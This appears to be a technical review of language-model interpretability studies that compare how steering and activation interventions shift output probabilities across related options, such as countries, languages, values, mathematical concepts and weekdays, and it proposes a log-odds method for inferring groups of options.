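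Averaged over test prompts, dual steering and simply adding the direction both made the target form dominant, but dual steering disturbed the other options less. This advantage depended on the direction. When the direction was the difference between two average activations, as in most steering studies, adding it kept the total share of the paired words roughly constant for several concepts, though the ranking of the other options could still change considerably.

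The probe, the prompt and the model are the same in these comparisons, so part of what looks like grouping comes from the steering method. Dual steering isn't a neutral standard either, because it is designed to keep unrelated shares steady. An option that gains under both methods is a better candidate for a group than one that gains only when the experimenter adds the probe. Park and colleagues steered only the last activation, where the output vectors alone determine how the shares change, and left the effects of steering earlier layers to future work.

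### Countries, regions and continents

A hierarchy offers a clearer test because it predicts which other answers should change. If a model comes to treat Tokyo as a French city, it should also place Tokyo in Europe, but if it comes to treat Tokyo as a Chinese city, it should still place Tokyo in Asia.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested this on four models with hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. To estimate how the activation of a child, such as "Tokyo", at an earlier layer affects the activation of its parent, such as "Japan", at a later layer, they averaged the Jacobian over eight examples. They then inverted the average to get a direction for each parent. To change a child's parent, they subtracted the old parent's direction and added the new parent's direction at every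 layer, at the last token of the child's name.

An edit counted as successful if it made the new parent more probable than the old one. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits succeeded 56% of the time, averaged over the five hierarchies, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same length. This is a fairly weak criterion, because a third answer can still be more probable than both. In a related test on the same model, the new parent ranked first among the listed choices after 31% of edits, up from 1% before editing.

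To measure side effects, Sakata and colleagues applied each edit to an input that had a different parent and that the model had originally answered correctly. They counted how often the answer became wrong.

| Source of the direction | Successful edits | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted child-to-parent map | 56% | 21% |
| Linear classifier | 35% | 19% |
| Average activation of the children | 16% | 6% |

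The method with the fewest side effects was also the least effective, and its ratio of side effects to successes was about the same as the best method's. A low side-effect score can therefore mean that an intervention is weak rather than precise. The scores also combine all the other parents, close or distant, so they don't show how the model groups them. One could test for groups by comparing how often an edit from Japan to France damages answers about Chinese cities and about Brazilian cities.

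The tests on higher levels come closer to this. The table gives results for places in Llama 3.1 8B, where every edit targeted only the country.

| New country | Country changed | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the same region | 42% | 85% stayed the same | 85% stayed the same |
| In another region of the same continent | 32% | 55% changed | 85% stayed the same |
| On another continent | 30% | 56% changed | 63% changed |

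When the team changed Tiberias's country from Israel to Morocco, for example, the model also favoured Northern Africa over Western Asia, and Africa over Asia. The directions for individual countries evidently carry information about larger areas too.

The edit was meant to change a city's country, but it changed the continent about twice as often as the country. In many cases the model must therefore have moved a city to another continent without moving it to the intended country. That is easier to explain if European countries share a feature and adding the direction for France strengthens it. The new country itself may need more specific information that the edit doesn't supply. A simple account in which the model works out the new country first and then looks up its continent doesn't fit these results.

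The 85% figures need some caution because an intervention that has no effect scores 100% on keeping things the same. The method that averaged the children's activations did slightly better at keeping the region and continent, at 86% to 87%, but it was the worst at changing them when it should have. Results also varied a lot between subjects and models. On the examples shared by all four models, the main version of the method changed research topics only 12% to 19% of the time, depending on the model.

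Sakata and colleagues found that a direction that recognises a parent often fails to change it. In Qwen3 14B, the directions for organisms identified the right parent 80% of the time but could change it only 12% of the time. Directions from one subject, such as people, also often recognised parents in another, such as organisations, but usually failed to change them. An experimenter who finds a direction by how well it recognises a concept therefore can't assume that steering along it will affect that concept, let alone its neighbours.

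### Related languages

Languages have known family relationships, so they are another way to check groups inferred from a model. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied four Germanic and four Romance languages in three models. For each of the 28 language pairs, they averaged the differences between the output vectors of words and their translations.

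They then compared these directions after rescaling the space by the covariance of all the output vectors. Under the theory they use, the directions for concepts that can be changed independently should then be at right angles. Most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly so. The overlap between the other pairs tended to follow linguistic similarity. For instance, the direction from Italian to Portuguese partly separated French texts from Spanish ones.

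Some of the overlap arises because two directions share a language. Even if every language had its own vector of equal length, at right angles to all the others, the directions from English to French and from English to German would have a cosine of one half, because both start from English. The informative pairs are therefore those with no language in common. Marinov and colleagues also found that directions involving German overlapped with a direction for capital letters, probably because German capitalises all nouns, so a spelling rule could make two languages look close.

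When researchers added a language direction to the model's activations, the log-odds between translated words moved in the expected direction and generally kept moving as they added more of it. This had a limited effect on the text the model wrote. The researchers suggest that a safety filter developed in English may partly carry over to Spanish or Portuguese, but they infer this from the angles between directions. A direct test would be to steer a model from English towards Spanish and compare how the odds of Portuguese words and equally common Swedish words change.

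### Human values

Values are harder to check because there is no agreed list of which ones belong together. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values in a circle. Neighbours on the circle, such as achievement and power, tend to support the same choices, while values on opposite sides, such as achievement and benevolence, tend to conflict.

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for connections among 17 values in two small models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT. They asked the models questions such as "Should I always be nice to others?" while assigning them different roles, such as an energy manager with a particular personality type. They also steered the models with 25 SAE features that were active on the words "your values", multiplying one feature at a time by 100.

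Kang and colleagues combined 101 role settings, one of them blank, with 25 features to get 2,525 sets of scores. They then used a standard algorithm to find values whose scores remained related after allowing for the others, and to draw arrows from some values to others based on that pattern. If the arrows represent real causes, changing one value should also change those its arrows lead to. They tested this prediction with new roles and questions, using a graph that GPT-4o drew from Schwartz's theory as a comparison.

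| Model and method | Model's graph: predicted values that changed | Model's graph: other values that changed | GPT-4o's graph: predicted values that changed | GPT-4o's graph: other values that changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, roles | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, SAE features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, roles | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, SAE features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

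The graphs found from the models' answers predict side effects, most clearly for SAE steering in Llama. In Gemma, SAE steering gave an advantage of only six points. The values that GPT-4o's graph predicted would change actually changed less often than the rest.

The comparison does not establish Kang and colleagues' conclusion that the models' values are structured differently from human ones. A circle shows which values are close and which are opposed, but it has no arrows. GPT-4o had to add them, so its graph may fail because of the arrows even if the models' values do form a circle. The scoring also counts any change in a value, up or down, so achievement rising while benevolence falls, as Schwartz's theory predicts, would count the same as both rising.

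A graph might also predict side effects for the simpler reason that some values change easily whatever one does to the model. If many arrows lead to those values, the graph will look accurate even if no value affects another. One could check this by comparing how often a value changes when the graph predicts it will with how often it changes under other interventions. A single SAE feature may also affect two values directly, and an algorithm given only the values could wrongly infer that one causes the other.

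SAE steering at least changed fewer values. The average feature changed about four of the 17 values in either model, while the average role changed 14.6 in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama. When an intervention changes only a few values, it is easier to see which ones change together.

### Mathematical concepts

Mathematical definitions determine which concepts include others. Every square is a rectangle, and every rectangle is a parallelogram. Every rhombus is also a parallelogram, so the rhombus and the rectangle are siblings. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) used relationships like these to test what steering vectors capture.

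He collected 201 concepts, 101 of them structures such as groups, graphs and metric spaces, and had a language model write up to 90 short texts about each. A concept's vector is the average activation at the end of its texts, minus the average over all concepts. He steered two versions of DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

#### Parents, children and siblings

For twelve pairs of parent and child concepts, Gangloff had the models continue texts about the child while he added or subtracted the parent's vector. He then ran the new text through the model without steering and measured how strongly its activations pointed along each concept's vector. These readouts aren't shares, so several concepts can rise together without others falling.

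Steering worked only within a narrow range of strengths, given here relative to the typical length of an activation. In the larger model, the parent's readout followed the steering at strengths from about 0.15 to 0.55. In the smaller one, the range began at 0.24 for subtraction and 0.36 for addition, and also ended at 0.55. Weaker steering had no clear effect, and stronger steering made the text incoherent.

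Within this range, the parent moved more on average than its children, siblings and ancestors, and much more than unrelated concepts. But its median rank by size of change was between 17th and 48th among 136 concepts, so using the largest changes to decide which concepts belong together would select many others before the parent.

How much the child concept moved depended on how Gangloff built the vector. The table gives the changes, in standard deviations, at a strength of 0.36. Gangloff made the vectors in the upper two rows by subtracting general mathematical texts, and those in the lower two by subtracting the average of all concepts.

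| | Parent, 7B | Child, 7B | Parent, 32B | Child, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General texts subtracted, vector added | +0.28 | +0.21 | +0.27 | +0.23 |
| General texts subtracted, vector removed | −0.37 | −0.47 | −0.32 | −0.37 |
| Average concept subtracted, vector added | +0.05 | −0.07 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| Average concept subtracted, vector removed | −0.20 | −0.16 | −0.29 | −0.22 |

Vectors of the first kind have a large component in common, so even unrelated concepts have nearly parallel vectors. Parent and child always moved together with these vectors, which is weak evidence of a strong link because the common component could produce the same result. Subtracting the average concept removes that component, and adding the parent then barely affects the child.

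Removing the parent concept still lowered the child, as one would expect if the child depended on features it shares with the parent. However, the texts were already about the child, so almost any disturbance would probably make them less so.

Beyond the useful range, the readouts can be badly misleading. When Gangloff subtracted the parent's vector at a strength of 1.3, the readouts of its siblings, children and ancestors rose by 25 to 143 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.8 to 9.5 for other concepts. Despite its size, this gap is not reliable evidence of a family, because the text consisted of things like stray punctuation and the readouts rose even though the vector was subtracted. Related concepts have overlapping vectors, so an unusual activation that scores highly on one tends to score highly on the others too.

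#### Reading a concept and writing it

Even within the useful range, the text changed much less than the readouts. In the smaller model, adding the parent's vector to a text about the child raised the frequency of the parent's name from 0.51 to at most 0.73 per 100 words. The name almost never appeared in answers to unrelated questions, such as how many seconds are in a week.

Gangloff also had another language model judge whether the steered text was more about the parent than the original text was. On those unrelated questions, inserting one sentence about the parent, without naming it, moved the readout by 0.15 standard deviations, and the judge detected the difference. Steering moved the readout by 0.21 standard deviations, but the judge rated the steered and original texts the same at least 95% of the time.

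The reason seems to be that the direction that detects a mathematical concept is almost at right angles to the direction that makes the model write the concept's name. Gangloff used the Jacobian lens to find the writing direction, which is the one that most raises the logit of the name's first token. Its cosine with the concept's vector was typically 0.01 to 0.02. A push along the concept's vector would therefore have to be 50 to 100 times as strong as one along the writing direction to raise that logit equally, and the text becomes incoherent far below that strength.

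For 48 emotions, the cosines averaged 0.06 and 0.09 in the two models, and the difference in effect was large. Gangloff ranked all tokens by how much each vector raised their log-probability.

| Vector added | Median rank of the name, 7B | Median rank of the name, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing direction | 1 | 1 |
| Emotion vector | 46–60 | 20–40 |
| Mathematical concept with an everyday name, such as "ring" | 160–200 | 1,900–3,700 |
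| Other mathematical concepts | 1,500–3,800 | 16,000–29,000 |

Random directions gave median ranks between 3,500 and 106,000. Many of the mathematical names are several tokens long, and their ranks use only the first token, so the comparison with emotions is less exact. But when Gangloff kept only single-token names, the mathematical vectors were still much less closely aligned with their writing directions.

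An experimenter should first check that a steering vector raises the share of its own concept's name. If that share hardly rises, the other names that gain share aren't good evidence about the concept's neighbours.

#### Closeness without direction

Gangloff then found that the vectors reflect how closely concepts are related in the definitions. For each pair of concepts, he divided the score of one concept's texts on the other's vector by the score of the other's own texts on that vector. The ratio was 0.72 to 0.85 for a parent and 0.52 to 0.59 for a grandparent, and it kept falling as concepts got further apart.

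The ratios don't reflect which concept includes the other. A text about squares is also about rectangles, but the reverse needn't hold, so the ratio should be higher from child to ancestor than from ancestor to child. This was true of only 54% to 59% of 520 pairs, which is consistent with chance. Ancestors also scored higher than unrelated concepts at the same distance in only 49% to 55% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance.

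Gangloff repeated the analysis without a neural network. He represented each text by its words and two-word phrases, giving more weight to those that were frequent in that text and rare elsewhere, and compressed the result to 512 numbers. These word statistics reproduced the decline with distance and also failed to show which of two concepts included the other. They were better than the concept vectors at identifying a text's concept. Given a text about a concept and one about something else, word statistics scored the first higher 98% of the time, compared with 72% to 79% for the concept vectors.

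When he removed the part of the vectors' ratios that word statistics could predict, the remainder no longer fell with distance, so the closeness could come entirely from similar vocabulary. Texts about squares and rectangles both mention sides and angles, for example, and a model could pick up that similarity without knowing any geometry. The same could be true in any study that infers groups from steering vectors, and researchers can check by running the same comparison on the texts behind the vectors.

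The models' activations also appear to encode more than which words occur together. Gangloff trained a linear classifier on the activations for statements such as "x is an abelian group", leaving out one structure at a time. The hardest false statements were near misses, in which the object belonged to the parent structure but not to the one named. The classifier ranked a true statement above a near miss about 85% of the time in the smaller model and 98% in the larger one, a task at which word counts failed.

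The concept vectors got one question of the same kind wrong. A group is abelian if the order in which you combine two elements doesn't matter. The integers under addition are abelian, and the group of rearrangements of three objects is not. Yet texts about the rearrangements scored higher on the vector for "abelian group" than texts about the integers did. The rearrangements are the standard first example of a non-abelian group, so texts about them are likely to discuss whether order matters. Two concepts can therefore be close by this measure because one is the usual counterexample to the other.

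Building the vector differently avoided much of the problem. Gangloff asked the model whether various objects were examples of a structure, and took the activation at the object's name, which came before the structure in the question. He then subtracted the average for objects that weren't examples from the average for those that were. For objects he had left out when building it, this vector ranked an example above a non-example 82% to 89% of the time, while the original vectors were at chance. But when he applied it to ordinary texts, it got at most two of the six closest comparisons right.

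## Moving a model step by step from one option to another

An experimenter can replace an activation with a series of points on a path between the activations for two options, rather than adding a steering vector to it, and record each option's share at each point. If the model's answer changes from "Monday" to "Thursday", the answers that appear along the way may be ones the model represents as between the two. Which answers appear depends on the path and on the layer where the experimenter replaces the activation.

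### Following a curve through the days

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and similar ones about months, letters and ages. For each answer, they averaged the last-token activations in layer 28 of 32 over all questions with that answer. They reduced these averages to 64 principal components and drew a smooth curve through them. The curve is a closed loop for weekdays and months, and open for letters and ages.

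They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each point on it is a list of shares, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. They measured the distance between two such lists, $p$ and $q$, as

$$d(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2},$$

which is zero if the lists are identical and one if no option has a share in both.

To move the model from one answer to another, they took 50 steps along either a straight or a curved path:

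$$\pi_{\text{straight}}(t)=(1-t)h_0+th_1,\qquad \pi_{\text{curved}}(t)=s\big((1-t)u_0+tu_1\big).$$

Here $t$ runs from zero to one, and $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the average activations for the two answers. The point on the activation curve at position $u$ is $s(u)$, and $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the two answers' positions on the curve.

On the curved path, the share passed from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent, and near the middle, tokens unrelated to days sometimes had a larger share than any single day.

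The correlations in the table compare distances between activations with distances along the output curve. The last two columns add up the outputs' distances from that curve over the 50 steps.

| Task | Correlation, along the activation curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, curved path | Straying, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
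| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it. The search started from a straight line but ended closer to the activation curve. On a measure where 1 means lying exactly on that curve, the paths they found scored 0.77 for weekdays and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.42 and 0.24 for straight lines.

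In another experiment, they placed unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", on a five-by-five grid. The prompt contained only a long sequence of words produced by walking from one grid position to the next. They then fitted a surface to the model's activations. When they moved along this surface in one dimension of the grid, the model's position in the other dimension hardly changed. This suggests that a prompt can lead a model to represent otherwise unrelated words as neighbours.

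### How much of the order comes from the method

The activation curve passes exactly through the average activation for every answer. Between Monday and Thursday, it passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, where one would expect the model to answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". Much of the orderly succession of answers therefore follows from how the experimenters drew the curve.

For letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues also supplied the order. For weekdays and months, they inferred it from the activations, using the angle of each average in the plane of the first two principal components. These angles follow the calendar, which is a real finding but doesn't require an intervention.

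The very high correlations are also partly a result of the method. If both curves pass through 91 ages in the same order, an answer 50 years away is about 50 steps along either curve, even if the steps vary in length. The straight-line correlations aren't a fair baseline, because they too use distances along the output curve. The direct distance between two lists of shares with no options in common is one, whether the ages are 10 or 70 years apart. The 70-year gap is longer only when the steps between them are added up.

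The jump on the straight path is also less surprising than it looks. Layer 28 is close to the output, so the logits should change roughly in proportion to the activation. Halfway along a straight line, each logit should then be about halfway between its values at the two ends. Suppose the logits for Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday are 10, 6, 3 and 2 when the answer is Monday, and 2, 3, 6 and 10 when it is Thursday. When the answer is Tuesday, let them be 6, 10, 6 and 3.

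| Point on the path | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 98% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight path, a third of the way | 83% | 8% | 3% | 6% |
| Straight path, halfway | 41% | 9% | 9% | 41% |
| Curved path, a third of the way | 2% | 96% | 2% | 0% |

The straight path goes from Monday to Thursday without Tuesday or Wednesday ever leading, even though the logits follow calendar order. If the logits for Monday had been 10, 9, 6 and 2, Tuesday and Wednesday would each have had 41% at the halfway point. Whether a straight path skips the days in between can therefore depend on how steeply the logits fall off around the right answer, which is visible in the model's ordinary outputs.

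The straight and curved paths also differed in how much of the activation was replaced. Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation on the straight path, but only the 64 components on the curved path, keeping the rest of the prompt's own activation. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) limited both paths to 64 components, using the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The two paths then strayed from the output curve by about the same amount. The average was 0.101 for both paths on weekdays, and 0.112 for the straight path and 0.115 for the curved path on months. On letters, the curved path strayed slightly less. These results are inconclusive because neither intervention was very effective. For weekdays, the target day was the top answer at the end of the path for only 29% of pairs.

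Oozeer and colleagues also built paths without using the order of the answers. They trained a network to map activations to points whose distances matched the differences between the model's outputs, then looked for the shortest path on that map. Like dual steering, this method chooses a path by its effect on the outputs. The new paths visited 63% of the weekdays in between but only 14% of the ages, compared with 95% of the ages for a curve that followed the known order. The top answer on the new age paths was still an age at every step, so the model can move from one age to a much later one, skipping most of the ages in between, without giving another kind of answer.

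A more independent test would get the intermediate states separately from the path. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) does this in image generators, using prompts for five ordered attributes of a concept. It uses only the first and last attributes to define a straight path, and finds that the activations for the other three lie off it.

### Steps at layer 2

In *Spokes, Not a Ring* (October 2026), Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim argued that the days of the week behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." and averaged the layer 2 activations for each day at the token naming it. They then drew a closed curve through the seven averages in calendar order, after checking that the shortest tour through them gave the same order.

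They then moved around the curve in equal steps. The output at the end of the sentence barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. When they moved around a curve in layer 28 instead, the output changed more smoothly.

Gupta and colleagues also measured how much a small change in layer 2 affected the layer 28 activation at the end of the sentence. The effect was smallest around the seven days, and these stable regions extended towards the centre of the circle and beyond its edge, like spokes. The table shows how much larger the effect was between days than at the days themselves.

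| Model | Change along the curve | Changes in all directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7 times | 1.12 times |
| Mistral 7B | 6.7 times | 1.30 times |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.3 times | 1.01 times |

The evidence for stable regions is therefore strong for movement from one day towards the next, at least in the two larger models, but much weaker for disturbances in general. In GPT-2 XL, there is almost no sign of stable regions in directions other than along the curve.

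After these sentences, day names had only about 2% of the next-token probability, so most of the measured change wasn't substitution between days. On the questions Wurgaft and colleagues used, day names had 74%, and the steps appeared there too when Gupta and colleagues changed the day in layer 2.

#### Masking the names of the days

The steps might exist only because the vocabulary has seven names for days and nothing in between. To check this, Gupta and colleagues masked 14 tokens, each day's name with and without a leading space, and recalculated the output. If only those tokens' logits had moved, IIA implies that the masked output would have stayed the same along the curve. It still changed fastest between days, though it changed less than it had before masking.

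Random sets of 14 tokens showed the same seven peaks. The tokens with the clearest pattern weren't names of days, and their output vectors were no more similar to the day names' output vectors than a random token's was. Overlap between output vectors is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern.

This control removes the names of the days from the output but not from the input. A sentence about a weekday normally contains one of seven words, and in layer 2 the activation is probably still close to the one that word produces alone. If so, the later layers rarely received an activation halfway between those for two days during training. Steps in layer 2 may therefore reflect the words the model reads more than how it represents time.

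### Looking for something between the days

The letters task shows why an orderly path isn't enough to establish a continuous concept. Share can move smoothly from C to D and then to E, even though no letter lies between C and D. The order shows which options are neighbours, but establishing that the points between them mean anything requires other evidence.

Gupta and colleagues looked for three things that might lie between two days. The most natural candidate is time of day, since late on Monday is close to Tuesday. They gave the model sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. Later times shifted the activation towards the next day, but by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases like "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

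They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the day halfway along the curve towards its neighbour. This changed the predicted time by about a minute. An equally large push off the curve, based on the difference between late and early times, changed it by one to two hours. The model evidently represents time of day along a different direction from the one that leads from Monday to Tuesday.

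Uncertainty was another candidate, because the activation of a model that is uncertain between two days might be halfway between them. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, along the radius for one of the two days. The activation was 21% to 27% closer to the centre when the sentence was evenly balanced between the days than when it was certain. These results are clearest for days two or three apart, since the activations for adjacent days overlap too much to separate cleanly in most wordings.

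Wurgaft and colleagues found a compatible result in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. When they asked it to add more days, its answers became less certain and the activations formed a separate circle. Moving around a circle of less certain answers still shifted share from one day to the next in order. In both studies, uncertainty had its own dimension rather than lying between the days.

Gupta and colleagues took about 33,000 excerpts of web text that ended in a day of the week. At first, the activations seemed to fill much of the space between days. The researchers then replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six, and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This removed the effect that the preceding text had on all seven days equally, and what remained formed seven clusters.

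Together, these tests make it unlikely that the curve represents a continuous scale of time, though it could still represent some other concept. Weekdays are a favourable case for finding separate states. Temperature and colour would be a fairer test because their intermediate values have obvious meanings. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) has applied a similar step-by-step method to both in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, but it arranges the points by their known temperature or hue, so an orderly result would again be partly due to that arrangement.

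### Why the layer matters

Layer 28 gives smoother results because little computation remains after it. Gupta and colleagues found that the contrast between days and the gaps between them grew as a change passed through more layers. A change in layer 2 passes through most of the network, which can pull an intermediate activation towards one day or the other.

Near the output, softmax makes the transition gradual whatever the options are. If the log-odds of "Monday" against "piano" fall from 4 to −4 in four equal steps, Monday's share of their combined probability goes from 98% to 88%, 50%, 12% and 2%. A smooth change in layer 28 is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the points in between.

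The effect of an intervention also depends on its position. On the questions about adding days, changing the activation at the day named in the question produced the expected answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14, but never by layer 22. Changing the activation at the answer position did not work until layer 18, and worked 83% of the time by layer 31. Gupta and colleagues' layer 2 intervention therefore changed the day in the question, while Wurgaft and colleagues' layer 28 intervention changed the answer. The two sets of results are compatible, and the dispute is mostly about whether a smooth result near the output shows that the concept is continuous.

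Between these layers, the model may not use a circle of days or months. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B computes "six months after August" by adding 6 and 8 in layer 18, then converting 14 to February. They could not reliably find the circle at the answer position until around layers 22 to 25. When they copied part of the activation for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February".

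Copying in the other direction, from the question about months into an addition problem, raised the probability of both 14 and 114. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't represent the hundreds place in questions about months, where sums are always small. Grouping answers by this result would put 14 with 114 rather than with 13 or 15.

Another of their interventions, ablating two neurons in layer 18 that help distinguish odd sums from even ones, did move share to neighbouring answers. On questions about months, the correct answer lost share to nearby months of the wrong parity. This is ordered substitution, but it came from damage to arithmetic rather than from movement around a circle of months.

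### A boundary between 9 and 10

Numbers are the opposite case, in which a quantity increases evenly but its written form changes abruptly. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, tested whether models separate numbers at 10 and 100, where the numbers gain a digit. In all six models, the activations for 9 and 10 were further apart than their sizes would predict, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.3 compared with other neighbouring numbers. There was no such gap around 15.

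The boundary seems to come from how numbers are written. Temperatures showed no gap between "cold" and "hot", a distinction that depends more on meaning. Only two of the models, Gemma and Qwen, could reliably sort numbers by number of digits. If share jumped at 10 as an experimenter moved a model from 4 to 20, the jump might therefore reflect how the numbers are written rather than a concept of small and large numbers.

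Cacioli then asked Llama 3 8B Instruct which of two numbers was larger, and pushed its activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. The gap between the logits of the two answers was normally about 8, and he measured how much the push changed it.

| Layer | Change from the category direction | Change from random directions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.621 | 0.009 | 70 |
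| 8 | 0.242 | 0.006 | 44 |
| 16 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 23 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 34 |
| 27 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 12 |

The push had its largest effect in early layers and only a small one in later layers, where the gap between the two groups of numbers was clearest. It raised the model's confidence in layer 5 but lowered it in layer 8.

Part of the decline may come from the length of the pushes. Cacioli set this length by the size of the weights in a linear model that predicts which group a number belongs to. Such a model needs smaller weights when the groups are further apart, so the pushes were probably shortest where the separation was greatest. Random pushes of the same length also had less effect in later layers. Between layers 5 and 16, the effect of the category direction fell about 35-fold, but its ratio to the effect of random pushes fell only about sixfold.

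The remaining decline is substantial, but it is in one model's confidence rather than in the shares of several competing options. An experimenter who chose layer 16 because the two groups were so clearly separated there would have found almost no effect on the answer, and could have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the distinction.

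## A procedure for estimating groups from interventions

No published study seems to have fitted a nested or mixed logit to a language model's shares under an internal intervention. Buchanan and Foster took utilities from a model's logits but changed only the prompt. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits a plain logit to a model's choices and rejects mixed logit because one model isn't a population of people with different tastes. Any procedure for finding groups this way is therefore a proposal, built from parts that researchers have tested separately.

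Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, came closest to this procedure. They took 780,000 tokens in context from the Pile, the training data of Pythia-14M, a very small open model. For each token, they estimated how the model's attention heads would respond if that token became slightly more common in that context in the training data. They then grouped tokens with similar responses into 510 clusters. One cluster contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" following a subject. The asterisk appears in different clusters when it means multiplication and when it marks italics. About half of the clusters matched an SAE feature from a larger Pythia model. But the method puts each token in context into at most one cluster, so it can't show overlapping groups, and it changes the weight of training examples rather than an activation.

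### Choosing options, prompts and interventions

The experimenter first fixes the options and the prompts. The prompts matter because the same token can behave differently in different contexts, as the asterisk does. The options should include some words that probably belong to no group but are about as common as the others.

The next step is to choose the interventions without looking at their effects on other options. To weaken support for "cat", for example, one might pick an SAE feature that is active on text about cats, without checking what ablating it does to "dog". Deng and colleagues chose components partly by how they changed the answers, which made some of their results circular. One could still use the effect on "cat" itself to set the intervention's strength, by weakening each feature until its own word loses one unit of log-odds against a fixed set of unrelated words.

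Some interventions should change several features together. If another feature can stand in for the one ablated, the shares may barely move, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the ablated feature has nothing to do with the options. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied three features in Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct that were active on text about philosophy, wonder and the limits of being an AI. When they suppressed one of these at a moderate strength, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup. When they suppressed all three, 4 of 12 recipes kept their layout but had placeholder codes in place of content. Five other sets of three features, matched for size, damaged the text in other ways but never produced these codes in 360 attempts.

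### Recording log-odds shifts

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show why raw shares make a poor record. Let $P$ be the total share of a set of tokens, such as the names of animals, and let $z_j$ be the rate at which a push changes token $j$'s logit. The set's share then changes at the rate

$$\frac{dP}{dt}=\sigma(z)\,\sqrt{P(1-P)}\;\rho .$$

Here $\sigma(z)$ is the standard deviation of the logit changes, and $\rho$ is their correlation with membership in the set. Both weight each token by its share. Shafran and Geva call the three factors capacity, responsiveness and alignment.

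Responsiveness depends only on a set's starting share of the probability. It is 0.5 for a set with half the probability and about 0.1 for a set with 1%, so the first set moves five times as fast if the other factors are equal. In tests on four models and 50 concepts, low responsiveness reduced the effect of steering by 95%, and low capacity reduced it by 84%. Low alignment could reverse the effect. As long as the steered text stayed fluent, the 2.5% of tokens that were already most likely received about 94.5% of the probability gained. A list of the biggest gainers would therefore mostly show which tokens were likely before the intervention.

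The starting shares cancel out in a log-odds shift. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly measures how much steering changes the gap between two answers' logits.

It is also best to keep the results for each prompt separate at first, because averaging too soon could hide an effect that is strong in some prompts and reversed in others. Shafran and Geva found the direction that best promoted a concept in one context, then tried it in others, where it kept at most 40% of its alignment, and less than 10% in early layers.

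### A matrix for cat, dog, car and bus

Suppose an experimenter weakens one feature for each of four words and records these shifts in log-odds against unrelated words.

| Feature weakened | Cat | Dog | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | −1 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs | −0.8 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cars | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.7 |
| Buses | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | −1 |

The next step is to subtract each row's average. The first row averages −0.45, so it becomes −0.55, −0.35, 0.45 and 0.45. This removes whatever the intervention did to all four words equally.

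If a fifth intervention disrupts the model and lowers all four words by 3, the columns for cat and car have a correlation of 0.74, although no intervention links these two words in particular. Subtracting the row averages changes the correlation to −0.96. With two groups, one has to be above the row average whenever the other is below it, so the negative sign doesn't mean that the model treats cats and cars as opposites. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that a similar uniform pattern was the largest source of variation in a matrix of model responses.

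A simple measure of how differently two options $i$ and $j$ respond to $R$ interventions is

$$d_{ij}=\sqrt{\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left(\Delta_{ri}-\Delta_{rj}\right)^2},$$

where $\Delta_{ri}$ is the shift of option $i$ under intervention $r$. Row averages cancel here, because each term is the change in the log-odds between the two options. Kovach and Tserenjigmid's test for nests uses the same kind of distance, with lists of options in place of interventions.

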